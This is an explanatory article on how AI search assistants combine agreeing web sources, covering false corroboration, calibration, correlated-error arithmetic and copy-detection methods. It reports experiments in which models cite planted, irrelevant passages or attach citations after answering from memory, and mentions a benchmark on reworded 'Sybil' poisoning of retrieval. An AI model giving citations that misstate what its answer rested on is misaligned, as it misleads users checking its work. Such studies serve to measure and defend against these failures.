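# Agreement among sources in AI systems: false corroboration, overconfidence and self-reinforcing information loops

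## How AI systems gather and weigh sources

AI search assistants, such as ChatGPT's web search and Google's AI Overviews, answer questions by fetching texts from the web and composing a reply from them. When several of those texts make the same claim, the reply tends to look well supported. Journalists, judges and scientists also treat agreement among sources as evidence, which is reasonable if the sources reached the claim independently, but sources on the web often haven't.

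In an invented example, a local history page says a bridge opened in 1894 because its author swapped two digits of the true year, 1849. Five other sites copy the date. When someone asks an AI assistant when the bridge opened, it answers 1894 and adds that six sources agree, though all six dates come from one unchecked mistake.

Each of the six pages is a *source*, a text that states the claim. A source's *origin* is the observation, measurement or original report that its evidence for the claim comes from, and all six pages share one origin. Sources are *independent* when their errors are unrelated, given the truth, so that a mistake about the date in one source makes a mistake in another no more likely. Independent sources must have different origins, but that is not always enough. Two gauges can take separate readings and still both be wrong because they share a faulty power supply. *Provenance*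 is the record of where a text or claim came from and the steps it passed through. For the five copies, this record would lead back to the history page. The agreement the assistant reported is *false corroboration*, which is agreement among sources that appear independent but share an origin.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the answers turn out to be right. Of the answers an assistant gives with 90% certainty, nine in ten should be correct. If only seven in ten are, the assistant is overconfident. This can easily happen when it counts six copies of one source as six independent sources.

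### From question to answer

These assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step gives a language model relevant texts before it answers. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. Without the search step, the model has only its parametric memory, the information stored in its internal numbers during training.

People rarely phrase questions as good search terms, so the system first rewrites them. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", review the results, and then send narrower queries to other providers. Google runs several searches at once, which it calls query fan-out. Its 2026 guide for website owners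 gives the example of a lawn full of weeds, for which the model might generate separate searches about herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and prevention. In the bridge example, each extra search gives the system another chance to retrieve the same wrong date from a different web address.

These searches run against an index, a stored copy of the web that crawlers keep up to date and software can search quickly. Indexes for AI systems increasingly work with passages instead of whole pages. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, split their documents into chunks of roughly 100 tokens (words or parts of words).

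The system then ranks the passages. The older method scores a passage higher if it contains the query's terms, and rare terms count for more. The newer method compares *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers, often hundreds long, that a neural network computes from texts. Training adjusts the network so that texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, get lists that point in nearly the same direction, while the lists for unrelated texts point in different directions.

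The usual measure of "nearly the same direction" is *cosine similarity*. Multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. The score does not measure whether a passage is true. A passage that dates the bridge's opening to 1849 and one that dates it to 1894 will both score high against the question, because both are about the opening.

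At web scale, a retrieval system cannot compare a query with every passage. Microsoft's *Grounding at scale* (2026), which describes a retrieval system called Web IQ, explains how its index finds approximate nearest neighbours by following links between nearby embeddings. This makes the search much faster but slightly less complete. Many systems combine keyword and embedding search. Google Cloud's *Your RAGs powered by Google Search technology, part 2* describes a commercial product that merges the results of both and then re-ranks them with another model.

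AI systems keep only a few of the passages they retrieve. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, retrieved 30 candidates per question by keyword, re-ranked them, and kept five. Microsoft's Web IQ can build what the company calls evidence objects, which are passages with their provenance and enough surrounding text to make sense away from the page. Microsoft says this provenance leads back to the source page, but it doesn't describe any step that works out where the page's author got the claim.

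Several retrieved passages may come from the same source. Khan and Bhuyan tested 499 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of real user queries, and for 186 of them all five retrieved passages came from a single document. On those questions, a system that measured support by counting matching passages could have treated one document as five agreeing sources.

The chosen passages, the question and some instructions go into the model's *context*, the text on which it bases its next words. Khan and Bhuyan instructed the model to answer only from the numbered passages, end every sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient. The model then produces the answer token by token.

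AI systems add citations in different ways, though the results look identical to a reader. Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents that support it. Others write the answer with the retrieved passages as input but still look up the citations afterwards. In the setup Khan and Bhuyan used, the model writes the citation markers as part of the answer.

### Where agreement enters

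Agreement among sources can affect the outcome at three points, even though no step described so far requires counting sources.

The least visible weighing of sources happens in the context, the text from which the model produces its answer. If four of five passages date a bridge to 1894, that date appears in the context four times and "1849" perhaps once. No code counts the mentions. Any weight the repetition has comes from the model's training, and measuring it takes experiments. Bing's *Evolving role of the index*, a post by three Microsoft employees on how search indexes must change to serve AI answers, points out that several sources might collapse into a single statement. The reader then can't tell whether the statement rests on several separate investigations or on one repeated error.

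A developer can also write a program that counts agreement explicitly. It might have the model answer from each passage separately and return the most common answer, or score each passage by how many others match it. With six pages for 1894 and one for 1849, the wrong date wins six votes to one. If the program reports the vote share as its confidence, that confidence is 86%. More sophisticated versions weight each vote by an estimate of the source's reliability. This helps little if the estimate is based on general reputation, since a reputable site can also copy a wrong date.

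Similarity measures can also create false corroboration or help prevent it, depending on how a program uses them. A program that treats similarity between passages as agreement will give copies a high score because their wording matches, while one that uses similarity to find duplicates will discard the copies. Language models do the latter, according to Bing's *Does Duplicate Content Hurt SEO and AI Search Visibility?*, by grouping near-duplicate pages into a cluster and choosing one page to represent it. The chosen page may be an outdated version. Bing also warns that when other sites republish an article, the original becomes harder to identify.

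How much such a filter removes depends on what it treats as a duplicate. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) started with a benchmark collection of 973,367 evidence passages and merged those with identical titles and text. This removed 464,067 rows, nearly half, while the system kept a record of where each copy had appeared. The rule catches only exact copies. If the five sites pasted the history page's paragraph under the same title, the filter would reduce six pages to one, and the vote on the bridge would be one to one. But if each site rewrote the paragraph in its own words, all six pages would get through, and they would look more independent than exact copies.

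### What the makers disclose

OpenAI writes that ChatGPT ranks search results by "multiple factors" meant to help users find relevant and reliable information, but it doesn't list them. According to Google's guide, the company's ordinary search ranking retrieves the pages, and its systems then review specific information in them to generate the response. The guide's closest mention of agreement among sources is a warning to marketers that seeking "inauthentic mentions" across the web "isn't as helpful as it might seem", because ranking favours high-quality content and other systems block spam. The guide doesn't specify how helpful seeking such mentions is, and it doesn't address honest copying like that in the bridge case.

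Bing's post on the index discusses the problem more openly than the other documents. It says an index for AI answers should track how much weight each source carries as evidence, record contradictions instead of silently picking a side, and let the system decline to answer when support is missing, stale or conflicting. The post acknowledges that the industry is "still learning" how to measure these things rigorously, and it doesn't specify any weights, thresholds or method.

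These companies say publicly that they rank, cluster and filter sources, but they don't explain what a second page adds once a first has stated the date, whether a rewritten copy counts as a new source, or what happens when one careful page contradicts six careless ones. Practice may also differ within a single company. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, the company's AI Overviews and its more conversational search feature, AI Mode, may use different models and techniques.

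Asking a second assistant is a weaker check than it seems, because assistants can share search infrastructure. Microsoft says the infrastructure behind Web IQ powers both Copilot and ChatGPT. In 2024, an OpenAI vice president named Bing as one of ChatGPT's search suppliers, though Fortune (2024) reported that the company had not named the others. Two assistants that give the same date for the bridge may have found it through the same index.

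### Citations and causes

Users can't see how an AI system weighs its sources, so they can inspect only the citations. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the source and check that it supports the answer. This is good advice, but the check shows only whether the cited page supports the answer, not whether the page influenced it.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the document was also among those retrieved and causally affected the claim. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that confirms it. If the model took the answer from the page, the citation is faithful. If the model answered from parametric memory and then attached a matching page, which the paper calls post-rationalization, the citation is correct but unfaithful, even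 though the output is identical.

The researchers tested for this in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained specifically to give cited answers. They let it answer a question, took a short phrase to which it had attached a citation, added the phrase to the end of another passage, and ran the question again. In one run the phrase was "Carl Weathers", the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, and the passage was about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. Command R+ cited the Nixon passage as a source for the casting. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of the cases counted when the passage came from an unrelated question, and in 57% when it was one the model had judged relevant but not cited.

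The 57% covers only the 476 of 702 runs in which the original phrase turned up again in the new answer. Over all 702 runs, the rate would be 39%. Khan and Bhuyan, who repeated the test with tighter controls, object to that filter because in their own runs the phrase came back in 60 to 74% of answers even when they had planted nothing. Their own rates were also much lower. Their model, the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, followed the planted words in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets drawn from Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set of web texts. Part of the gap may arise because Command R+ could add the doctored passage to the citations it already had, while Qwen was allowed one citation per sentence and had to drop a good source to cite the doctored one. Both experiments measure how easily stray words attract a citation, so neither shows what share of citations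 are unfaithful in everyday use.

Training a model to find right answers doesn't seem to remove this tendency. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the final answer. Two had rates close to the original model's, and one did slightly worse. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so the tests could have missed a smaller improvement.

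A citation list can also leave out passages that affected the answer. Faizan and Alharthi tested for this by removing retrieved documents one at a time and generating the answer again. In their worked example, a small model was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It retrieved ten documents and cited the right two. Removing one of the cited documents had only a weak effect by the paper's measure, while removing any of seven uncited documents shifted the output. This evidence is thin because it comes from a single question and the measure mostly tracks changes in wording. The average score across the ten documents was 0.97 on a scale that ends at 1, so almost any removal led the model to rewrite nearly the whole answer. The removed documents may have influenced the answer, or the model may just word its answer differently each time.

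Publishers face the same difficulty. Bing now offers them a tool that shows when AI answers cite their pages and how those citations change over time. But the owner of the history page could see citations for 1894 accumulate without learning whether the page had supplied the date or only matched it.

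## When agreement among sources is evidence

Agreement supports a claim only if the sources would have been less likely to agree on it had it been false. The six pages that date the bridge to 1894 are poor evidence, because a single mistake was enough to make them all wrong. To get from "six sources agree" to "the claim is probably true", a reader needs three premises:

1. Each source is better than chance, meaning that it is more likely to state the claim if the claim is true than if it is false.
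2. The sources' errors are independent.
3. Nobody selected the sources because they agree.

A handful of mediocre sources is enough for near certainty if all three conditions hold, but if one fails, they may provide no more evidence than a single source, and sometimes less.

### The arithmetic of independent reports

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false before anyone reads a source. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, is easiest to apply to *odds*, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

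Let a source of reliability r give the right answer with probability r, whichever answer is right. It affirms a true claim with probability r and a false one with probability 1 − r, so one affirming report multiplies the odds by r/(1 − r). If the errors are independent, n sources all affirm a true claim with probability rⁿ and a false one with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Starting from even odds, n agreeing reports therefore give:

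odds = (r/(1 − r))ⁿ

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) sets r at 0.65 to test how language models combine reports. At that reliability, each report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 1.86. One report makes the claim 65% likely to be true, three make it 86.5% likely, and six make it 97.6% likely.

Now suppose five of the six reports are copies of the first. The first raises the probability to 65%, and the other five leave it there, because they would match the first whether it was right or wrong. An assistant that claims 97.6% certainty is overconfident by almost 33 percentage points. In 1,000 such answers, it would make about 350 mistakes, whereas its stated confidence implies about 24.

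The same arithmetic shows why a vote share is a poor measure of confidence. When six pages say 1894 and one says 1849, 1894 has 86% of the vote. If those are the only candidates and the seven pages are independent, each with a reliability of 0.65, one vote on each side cancels out and the remaining five make 1894 about 95.7% likely. If the six pages are copies of a single source, they count as one vote against one, and the probability is 50%.

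### When the premises fail

A source that is right half the time on yes/no questions multiplies the odds by 1, so even a thousand such sources don't change them. When sources are right less than half the time, their agreement is evidence against the claim. If a claim starts at even odds and six independent sources that are each right 40% of the time all affirm it, it has only an 8% chance of being true.

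Sources that are usually right can still be usually wrong about a particular kind of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who usually judge guilt correctly may usually get it wrong when the witnesses seem honest but are lying. Similarly, local history pages might get most dates right but get them wrong for most bridges that replaced an older one on the same site.

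Reports can look different without being independent. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) imagines three analysts who predict that a firm will default. One has examined its audited accounts, another has payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction with different, detailed arguments, but all of them rely on one credit-rating report. Both groups are unanimous, but one bad credit rating could mislead everyone in the second group.

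Sources can err together without copying each other or communicating. Jurors who vote in secret can't influence each other's votes, but they have heard the same witnesses and sat in the same hot courtroom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that shared causes like these usually correlate errors. If one juror is wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, so the next juror is more likely to be wrong too. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independence between opinions. Which one applies depends on the causes behind the opinions, so a list of six different authors and publishers isn't enough to show that the sources are independent.

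Selection can make agreement worthless as evidence even if every source is independent and fairly reliable. Suppose a hundred independent pages with a reliability of 0.65 discuss a false claim. About 35 of them will affirm it. Someone who looks for six affirming pages will find them whether the claim is true or false, so finding them is not evidence for it.

A search system can make this selection without anyone intending it. If a user asks why the bridge opened in 1894, the query contains the date, and a keyword search will favour pages that contain it too. A milder version occurs when an assistant reads ten independent pages, six for the claim and four against, and cites only the six. The claim is about 77.5% likely given all ten pages, but would appear 97.6% likely from the six citations alone.

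### Sources that share some of their errors

Many sources are only partly independent. Two newspapers may each send a reporter to an event and also take material from the same press agency. Their agreement is stronger evidence than a single report but weaker than two fully independent ones.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much such sources are worth when they estimate a number. Suppose k sources have normally distributed errors with the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). The average of the k estimates then has an error variance of:

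σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

The average of n independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of independent sources:

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Ten sources at ρ = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. As k grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so no number of sources at ρ = 0.5 is worth more than two independent ones. Even a weak correlation imposes a limit:

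| Correlation between errors | 3 sources are worth | 10 are worth | 100 are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Clemen and Winkler call these upper limits "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, say that one more correlated expert adds "usually very little".

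Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled why experts' judgments are correlated and found that the correlation between the pieces of information experts use is central. They describe an earlier study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell each year. All of them received the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies the paper cites found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling.

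By the formula, a correlation of 0.60 would make the thirteen *Time* forecasters worth about 1.6 independent ones. That estimate is probably too low, because the formula needs the correlation between errors, and forecasts also move together when they are right. Two perfect forecasters, for example, would agree every year but make no errors.

The formula can also help in choosing sources. As Broomell and Budescu report, Hogarth showed in 1978 that adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation helps more than adding the one with the best individual record. For the bridge, a mediocre page based on the builder's accounts could be more useful than another excellent page based on the town history.

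Yes/no claims need a slightly different calculation, because an answer that is either right or wrong has no normally distributed error. Shao and colleagues calculated exactly how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each has a reliability of 0.65. They measured dependence as the correlation between one report being correct and another being correct. At a dependence of 0, the three reports are worth three independent ones and raise the probability of the claim from 50% to 86.5%. At 0.3 they are worth 1.702 reports and raise it to 74%, at 0.6 they are worth 1.274 and raise it to 69%, and at 1 they are worth one and raise it to 65%.

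The formula for normal errors gives values that are slightly too high here, 1.88 and 1.36 for the two middle cases. Counting the source only once, as some developers instruct language models to do, gives 65% in all four cases, which is too low unless the second and third reports add nothing.

### Juries and shared evidence

The best-known argument for trusting a majority dates from 1785, when the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem. It applies to jurors who vote independently on a yes/no question and each have the same probability, above one half, of being right. As a jury with an odd number of members grows, the probability that the majority is right increases and approaches 100%.

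If each juror is right 65% of the time, the majority is right 71.8% of the time in a jury of three, 85.1% in a jury of eleven, and about 99.9% in a jury of 101. These figures are lower than the ones for agreeing reports because they give the chance of a correct majority before anyone votes, and many majorities are narrow. The 97.6% figure is the chance that six sources are right once they have all agreed.

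Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, object that real juries rarely meet Condorcet's conditions. If every juror viewed the crime scene from a different angle and found a separate clue, a larger jury would bring in more evidence. But jurors in a courtroom all see the same evidence, so adding jurors doesn't add any. If the wind had blown an innocent person's hair to the scene, every juror might reasonably conclude that the person had been there.

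Their test for independence is to imagine an observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty". If the votes were independent given the truth, the observer could learn nothing about the eleventh vote from those ten mistakes. But the observer will infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to be wrong too.

In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. They define an ideal observer who doesn't know the truth but interprets the evidence as well as possible. Each juror has a better than even chance of matching that interpretation. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to match it, so individual misreadings stop mattering. But the majority's chance of being right only approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

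Suppose the evidence points the right way in 90% of cases, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. However large the jury, its majority will be right at most 90% of the time. If six jurors each have a 65% chance of matching the ideal interpretation of the evidence and all vote "guilty", guilt is about 88% likely, starting from even odds. Adding jurors who also vote "guilty" brings that closer to 90% but never past it. If a court demands 95% certainty, a unanimous vote won't be enough, whatever the size of the jury.

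Earlier models had allowed for other kinds of dependence, such as jurors who follow an opinion leader. Dietrich and List explain that in those models a larger jury still approaches certainty, though more slowly, as long as the votes aren't too strongly correlated. Shared evidence lowers the level of accuracy that a jury approaches as it grows.

Sources can share an error even if they never copy one another. Six historians might each read the town register and find that a bridge was built in 1894. Their agreement makes it unlikely that anyone misread the handwriting, but it does little to rule out a mistake by the clerk who recorded the year. A seventh historian reading the same register would add almost nothing, while a dated photograph of the half-built bridge could settle the question.

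If we consider only cases with the same evidence, the jurors' remaining errors would be independent. But in some of those cases the evidence will be misleading, and the jurors will mostly be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension in Condorcet's argument, because whatever secures independence tends to undermine competence, and the two assumptions are almost never justified together. A larger group may still be more reliable than a smaller one, but we can't conclude that a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

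### Witnesses and instruments

Philosophers have studied the same problem. Bara points to work from 2002 by Olsson and by Bovens and Hartmann, who used probability theory to ask when agreement among witnesses, or between repeated instrument readings, is genuine corroboration. Two invented cases show why the answer depends on how errors arise.

Two witnesses are asked what year a bridge was built, and there are a hundred equally likely answers. Each witness names the right year 20% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random, so one witness alone is probably wrong. But if two independent witnesses name the same year, it is about 86% likely to be right, because two random mistakes would rarely coincide. If the second witness merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 20%.

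Agreement on a specific detail can therefore be far stronger evidence than agreement on a yes/no question, so mistaking a copy for an independent source does more damage when the detail is specific. But some mistakes are easier to make than others, and an easy one can appear in several independent sources. For example, two careful people might both turn 1849 into 1894.

Suppose a kit tests water that has a 50% chance of containing lead. The kit has an even chance of working perfectly, and if it's broken, it gives a random answer each time. One positive result makes lead 75% likely. A second positive from the same kit raises this to 83%, since a broken kit might well have given a different answer the second time. If the second positive comes from a separate kit instead, the probability rises to 90%.

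If a broken kit instead keeps repeating its first answer, a hundred positives still leave the probability at 75%. Similarly, a hundred copies of a web page add no evidence to the original. Asking the same source again helps only if it could have answered differently when wrong.

### How people handle overlapping sources

Correcting for shared sources takes some thought, even when the overlap is easy to see. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people make this correction. Its results can be compared with those of experiments on how language models respond to repetition.

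The participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased estimate with independent errors. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D. This group could work out the estimates from B, C and D by doubling each average and subtracting A's estimate. The two groups therefore had the same information and should have given the same answers.

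In one task, the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, with an average of 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88 because A's high estimate counts several times. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. (The true number was 10, so double counting happened to help. On average it pushes estimates neither up nor down, but it makes them swing too far with A's errors.)

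The groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks. Participants who saw the averages earned about €2.70 less, almost half of what participants typically earned for accuracy. When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the stakes, people spent longer on the tasks but made the same mistake.

The researchers scored each answer for naivety, where 0 means the person fully corrected for the overlap and 1 means they simply averaged the four messages. In the basic version of the experiment, Enke and Zimmermann report that the median person scored 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 with separate ones. But most people corrected either almost completely or hardly at all.

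The bias disappeared when there were only two computers and one averaged message, although this was an easy test because the averaged message was already the right answer. When Enke and Zimmermann kept the two computers but showed more messages built from their estimates, average naivety rose by 0.34. The right answer was still there to copy, so arithmetic doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. The extra messages apparently made the overlap harder to notice or think through.

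Drawing attention to the overlap helped. In another version, participants switched between separate and overlapping messages, and the instructions told them to watch which kind they were getting. Nobody showed them how to do the calculation, but average naivety fell from 0.54 to 0.29, close to the 0.24 among people who had seen only separate estimates.

These participants knew exactly how the computers produced each message, which is more than a reader of six web pages usually knows. They gave only their best estimates, not how certain they were, so the experiments measured double counting but not the overconfidence it can cause. Enke and Zimmermann found signs of the same neglect when people read real newspaper reports of overlapping economic forecasts. This neglect also distorted prices when participants traded assets in an experimental market. They learned the true value and their own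 profits after every round but improved little, if at all.

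## What similarity between texts can and cannot show

An AI assistant that doesn't know where six web pages got a claim could compare their text and treat similar pages as copies. But it could mistake pages with separate origins for copies because they look alike, or miss a shared origin because the pages are worded differently.

| | Same origin | Different origins |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar text** | Five websites paste the same paragraph about a bridge | Two laboratories each measure a compound's melting point, and both report 114 °C |
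| **Different text** | Two newspapers write their own articles from one press release | A reporter describes the bridge's opening ceremony, and the builder's accounts list the wages paid that day |

A program that merges similar texts correctly merges the pasted paragraphs and keeps the reporter's and the builder's accounts apart. It gets the other two pairs wrong. The laboratories' reports look alike because there are few ways to write "the compound melts at 114 °C" and because both laboratories measured it correctly, so merging them would throw away a successful replication. The newspaper articles may share hardly a phrase, one starting with a new factory and the other with the mayor's reaction to it, so the program counts them as two sources. But if the press release they both relied on exaggerated the number of jobs, both articles are wrong.

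### The same text can be worth more or less

Bara proves that no rule based only on the reports can always give the right probability, because the same reports can come from copying or from independent work. Suppose two pages answer a yes/no question, both say yes, and each has a reliability of 0.65. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand and the pages are independent, the probability that yes is correct is:

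0.65² / (0.65² + 0.35²) = 77.5%

If one page copied the other, the probability is 65%. The reader sees the same two answers whether or not there was copying, and must choose one probability for both cases. The safest choice is halfway between the two correct probabilities, at about 71.3%, which is off by roughly 6.3 percentage points in each case. Any other number is further off in one of the cases, and Bara shows that choosing at random doesn't avoid this error. With six pages, the correct probabilities are 65% and 97.6%, so the unavoidable error grows to about 16 points.

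Knowing how common copying is would make the estimate right on average over many pairs. If half of all such pairs were copies, two matching answers would make the claim 69.4% likely to be true. That figure would be about 4 points too high for every copied pair and about 8 points too low for every independent one.

Real pages contain much more than a yes or a no, and some of the additional text may point to an origin. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) shows that a rule can always recover the origins from the text if and only if no two possible histories of the pages would produce the same text but group the pages differently by origin. The open web doesn't meet this condition, because an author can copy a date without credit or cite an archive without having visited it.

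Bara accepts that similarity can still be statistical evidence of a shared origin, and his theorem rules out only a method that is always right. How well similarity works in practice depends on the texts.

### How similarity filters perform

Bara tested a program that groups reports by wording. The program turns each report's explanation into an embedding, clusters explanations with high cosine similarity, and treats each cluster as a single source. To produce the reports, Bara had a small language model estimate the quarterly revenue of invented companies from short memos. Each memo gave figures for three parts of the business but not the total, which the model had to work out. For each company, he compared four reports based on a single memo with four reports based on four memos whose errors were independent. Before running the program, he replaced the model's explanations with stock text,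 worded similarly in one version and differently in another, and left the revenue estimates unchanged.

A perfect program would find as many clusters as there were memos, whatever the wording. Across 200 invented companies, changing the wording shifted the average number of clusters by 1.425. Going from one memo to four should have shifted it by 3 but shifted it by 0.040, which Bara couldn't distinguish from zero.

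Adjusting the similarity threshold didn't solve the problem. Bara first chose a threshold using a separate set of companies. At that threshold, the program merged 62.2% of the similarly worded pairs from different memos and split 84.6% of the differently worded pairs from the same memo. He then tried every threshold that could change the result, and the worse of the two error rates never fell below 84.6%.

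These mistakes also affected the program's confidence. When four reports from one memo were worded differently, the program's 95% ranges contained the true revenue 12.5 percentage points less often than when reports with the same four estimates were worded similarly.

The tiny effect of origin is not very surprising, because the stock text didn't draw on the memos, the estimates or the model's own explanations, and so contained no trace of the origin. The experiment therefore shows that wording can badly mislead such a program, but not how often it does so on real pages, where a copied phrase or an odd detail may reveal a text's origin. Bara calls it "a deliberately artificial stress test", but he had a good reason for the design. In a pilot, asking the model to write in different styles also changed how accurately it read the memos.

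Liu and colleagues wrote sets of four 40-word texts about invented products. In some sets, all four texts restated the same three facts from one promotional brief, each in a different genre. In others, each text had its own origin, such as laboratory tests or service data. Programs that looked for identical text or overlapping wording missed every shared brief, but one that compared sentence embeddings distinguished the two kinds of set. This was probably an easy test, because texts from one brief repeated the same facts while texts from separate origins reported different ones. Liu and colleagues describe it as a sanity check on deliberately structured text. The same program might well treat reports from two laboratories that measured the same melting point as coming from one source.

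Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, found that a word-overlap filter caught every near-identical copy but missed differently worded passages backing the same claim. A filter based on meaning caught more of these reworded passages, but only by flagging more legitimate pairs on the same topic. Honest pages about the same topic also resemble each other in meaning, so a filter strict enough to catch every rewritten copy is likely to discard some real corroboration.

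### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

Some similarities are much better evidence of copying than others. If two websites give the correct opening date for a bridge, they may both have looked it up. If both say 1731 when the bridge opened in 1862, coincidence is a poor explanation, because they could have given so many other wrong years.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this idea into a method for combining databases. It compares the values that sites give, such as dates or authors' names, so rewriting the surrounding text doesn't hide the copying. The calculation uses four quantities:

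- α is the probability, before anyone compares the sites, that one depends on the other.
- c is the probability that a copying site took any particular value from the other site.
- ε is the probability that a value is wrong if a site found it independently.
- n is the number of possible wrong values, all equally likely.

Two independent sites give the same wrong value with probability ε²/n. If one site copies from the other, the probability is cε + (1 − c)ε²/n, since the site either copied the mistake or made the same one itself. Dividing the second expression by the first shows how much a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying:

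(cn + ε − cε)/ε

The same reasoning gives a factor of (1 − ε + cε)/(1 − ε) for a shared correct value and 1 − c for each value on which the sites differ.

Suppose two sites each list the opening years of five bridges. With the settings Dong and colleagues used for their test on real data (α = 0.2, c = 0.8, ε = 0.2 and n = 100), the odds that one site copied the other start at 0.25. Each shared correct date multiplies the odds by 1.2, each shared wrong date by about 400, and each difference by 0.2.

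| Result for the five dates | Odds of copying | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|
| All match and are correct | 0.25 × 1.2⁵ | 38% |
| All match, but one is wrong | 0.25 × 1.2⁴ × 400 | 99.5% |
| Two match, one of them wrong, and three differ | 0.25 × 1.2 × 400 × 0.2³ | 49% |

A single shared mistake makes copying nearly certain if everything else on the sites also matches, but copying remains uncertain if they disagree about the other three bridges.

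The calculation requires knowing which dates are wrong, which is usually what people want to find out. Dong and colleagues therefore work in rounds. They estimate which sources depend on each other, give less weight to likely copiers, pick the most probable values, and use those values to estimate the dependence again.

In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source has all five right, but two others have copied from a source with several mistakes, so a simple vote gets three employers wrong. At first, the method gives an 87% chance of dependence between the fully correct source and another that shares three of its answers. After the first vote, those three answers all appear to be true, so the probability falls to 18%. The three sources that share mistakes still appear to be dependent, and the method gets four employers right. It gets the fifth right when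 it also estimates each source's accuracy. Without the check for copying, these estimates would have made the results worse, because the sources that agreed with each other would have looked the most accurate.

Dong and colleagues also tried the method on 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookshops. They checked the results for 100 books against the authors' names on the covers. A simple vote got 71% of the author lists right, and allowing for copying raised this to 83%. Also accounting for each shop's accuracy and for similar spellings raised it to 89%. The method identified 508 pairs of bookshops as likely to be dependent, but the researchers checked only the author lists, so the test doesn't show how many of those pairs involved copying.

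### When shared mistakes don't help

The method is weakest when there is only one claim to compare. With the same settings, if two pages share a single date, the probability of copying is 99% if the date is wrong and 23% if it is right. So a reader trying to find the true date by detecting copying would need to know it already. Other facts on the same pages may solve this problem, but a breaking news story might not offer any. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions two false reports that spread from source to source, each amounting to one striking claim: a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines.

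A shared mistake is also weaker evidence of copying when the mistake is easy to make. If there were only two possible wrong dates instead of a hundred, sharing one would multiply the odds of copying by about 8 instead of 400. The same is true if there are many possible wrong dates but half of the people who make a mistake choose the same one. Out-of-date information causes this problem too, because many sites may have recorded a person's employer correctly and never updated it. Dong and colleagues extended their method to allow for common errors, but someone still has to estimate how common they are.

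Copying from an accurate source is hard to detect because it leaves few shared mistakes. Missing it won't change which answer wins a vote, but will make that answer look better supported than it is. A method can also mistake two careful sites for copies when they match because both are right. If it assumes that sites are wrong 20% of the time, twenty shared correct dates make copying 91% likely. If the true error rate is 1%, the probability is only 23%. Dong and colleagues update the assumed error rate in each round, which should reduce this problem but depends on the method finding the right answers.

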